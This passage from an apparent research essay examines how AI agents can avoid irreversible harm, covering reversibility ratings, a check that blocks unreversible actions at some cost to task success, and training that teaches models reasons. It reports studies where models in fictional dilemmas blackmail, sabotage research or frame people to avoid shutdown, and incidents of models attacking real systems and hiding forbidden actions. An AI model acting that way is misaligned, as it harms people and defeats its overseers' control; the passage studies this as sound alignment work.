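The scale gives the key and the log of mouse movements the same rating, since neither can be recovered if it is deleted without a copy. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and say that reversibility can't replace a judgement of severity. Even reversibility depends on what people care about. If a colleague has edited a file since the agent changed it, restoring the old version undoes the agent's change but also destroys the colleague's work. At R2, somebody has to decide which differences are acceptable. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools from their own draft register, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, only 75 ratings matched the register. Some of the disagreements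 were about whether an outsider might notice the change and who could undo it.

An agent that needs approval also has to wait when the user is asleep. Waghmare and Sufi applied the check to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, and it would have interrupted them 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. A cruder rule that asked before every change would have interrupted them 1,895 times. The finer scale therefore did not reduce interruptions on these tasks, although it caught more of the actions that attackers had planted in other runs.

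Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a stricter check. They wrote down by hand how each tool's effects could be reversed, and their system blocks any action it can't find a good enough way to reverse. The table shows the fraction of tasks that three of the six models completed successfully with and without this check.

| Model and task | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
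| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, retail | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, airline | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The check helped four weaker models with airline bookings, presumably by stopping bad changes. It mostly lowered the scores of the two stronger models, and it raised scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Armstrong predicted this kind of loss when he said that a robot sometimes has to kick over the bucket. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so we can't tell from them whether the loss was worth it.

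### Training on cases and training on reasons

If fixed rules are too blunt, the model itself has to be cautious, even in situations its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training models at Anthropic to behave well in such situations. It studies a different kind of misconduct, in which a model facing a fictional dilemma blackmails someone, sabotages research or frames a person for a crime, usually to protect its goal or avoid being shut down. The work is still useful here because it compares training on good behaviour with training on the reasons for it.

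The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that were much like the test and in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 per cent to 15. They then generated new examples by giving the model extra instructions, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still declined in every example, but it now tended to discuss its values and explain its choice. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and using three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

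The most efficient training used conversations quite unlike the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, without using tools or being in any danger itself. This worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on test-like examples had not reduced misconduct on such audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on the test-like examples. That model almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those examples.

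Bad explanations don't help much. As the last step in preparing the advice, a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent instead of about 1, even though the advice covered the same dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 per cent to 19, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

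The pattern matches the experiments on multiplication, where a network learned from intermediate steps what it had not learned from answers alone. A decision to keep the footage is consistent with many reasons, and an explanation rules out most of them. For option value, the useful explanation would include who might want the footage and what they would lose without it. Training on reasons therefore works partly by giving the model information about ends, so its success is not evidence that a model can preserve option value without knowing them.

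How far the benefit extends is less certain. Seven months after this study, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was describing the priorities of another Anthropic team, which had been investigating incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed, on older models and a limited set of tests, that some training generalizes much better than other training, and they don't claim that it generalizes everywhere. Neither team trained a model to explain why it should keep things and then tested it on kinds of things it hadn't seen.

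### What the models had already read

Before the training described above, all these models had been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want, which makes their successes hard to interpret. Suppose an assistant trained on examples of careful tidying keeps the key to the backup. The examples may have taught it to protect options without learning what they are for. Or it may have already learned from the earlier text why people want access to their backups, and the examples may only have led it to use that information.

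Several results suggest that models' careful behaviour often draws on text from earlier in their training. A single line in a prompt changed what 36 agents did, and more time to reason changed what gpt-oss-120b did, though neither taught the models anything. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on this earlier text when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about another AI. When they trained a model on more stories about well-behaved AIs and kept the rest of its training the same, it misbehaved less.

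However, a model can learn bare rules from reading as well as an understanding of ends. It may have seen "ask before you delete anything" thousands of times, and it could follow that advice without considering what anyone might need. Failures are just as ambiguous, because the agents that cancelled the flight had surely learned that travellers want to travel.

An agent's explanation of its choice won't settle this either. Even an explanation that looks sincere may not describe what produced the behaviour, and newer models write down less of their thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers may instead have to inspect the network's internal activity and check whether its representation of what the user wants affects the agent's decision.

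The existing tests can't distinguish between the explanations, because they use familiar things. Liu and colleagues can generate new tasks automatically, so a model can't have memorized the answers, but it may still know why people want flights, folders and bank accounts. One solution is to train a network from scratch on records that contain no human writing, as researchers did with the network that learned to experiment before acting. The new network's successes would then have to come from the demonstrations. But a small network might fail because of its size or a lack of data, and its results might not apply to the large models that people use.

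A better test would still use a large model, but with fictional ends. Researchers could invent a community that stores unfamiliar objects for ceremonies, and use the document training that Kutasov and colleagues developed to teach some copies of the model what each ceremony requires. They would give all the copies the same demonstrations of keeping and discarding objects, then have them choose which to keep from a full shelf of new objects. If the copies that weren't trained on the documents chose as well as the others, the demonstrations would have been enough without knowledge of the ceremonies.

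The invented ends should also conflict with ordinary ones. If the community values damaged copies and has no use for intact ones, a model that relies on its general training will keep the wrong objects. The demonstrations should include damaged objects such as books and coins, but nothing like a cracked bell. A model that has learned only which objects people kept may have no basis for keeping the bell, while one that has learned what purpose the damage serves can infer that somebody will want it.
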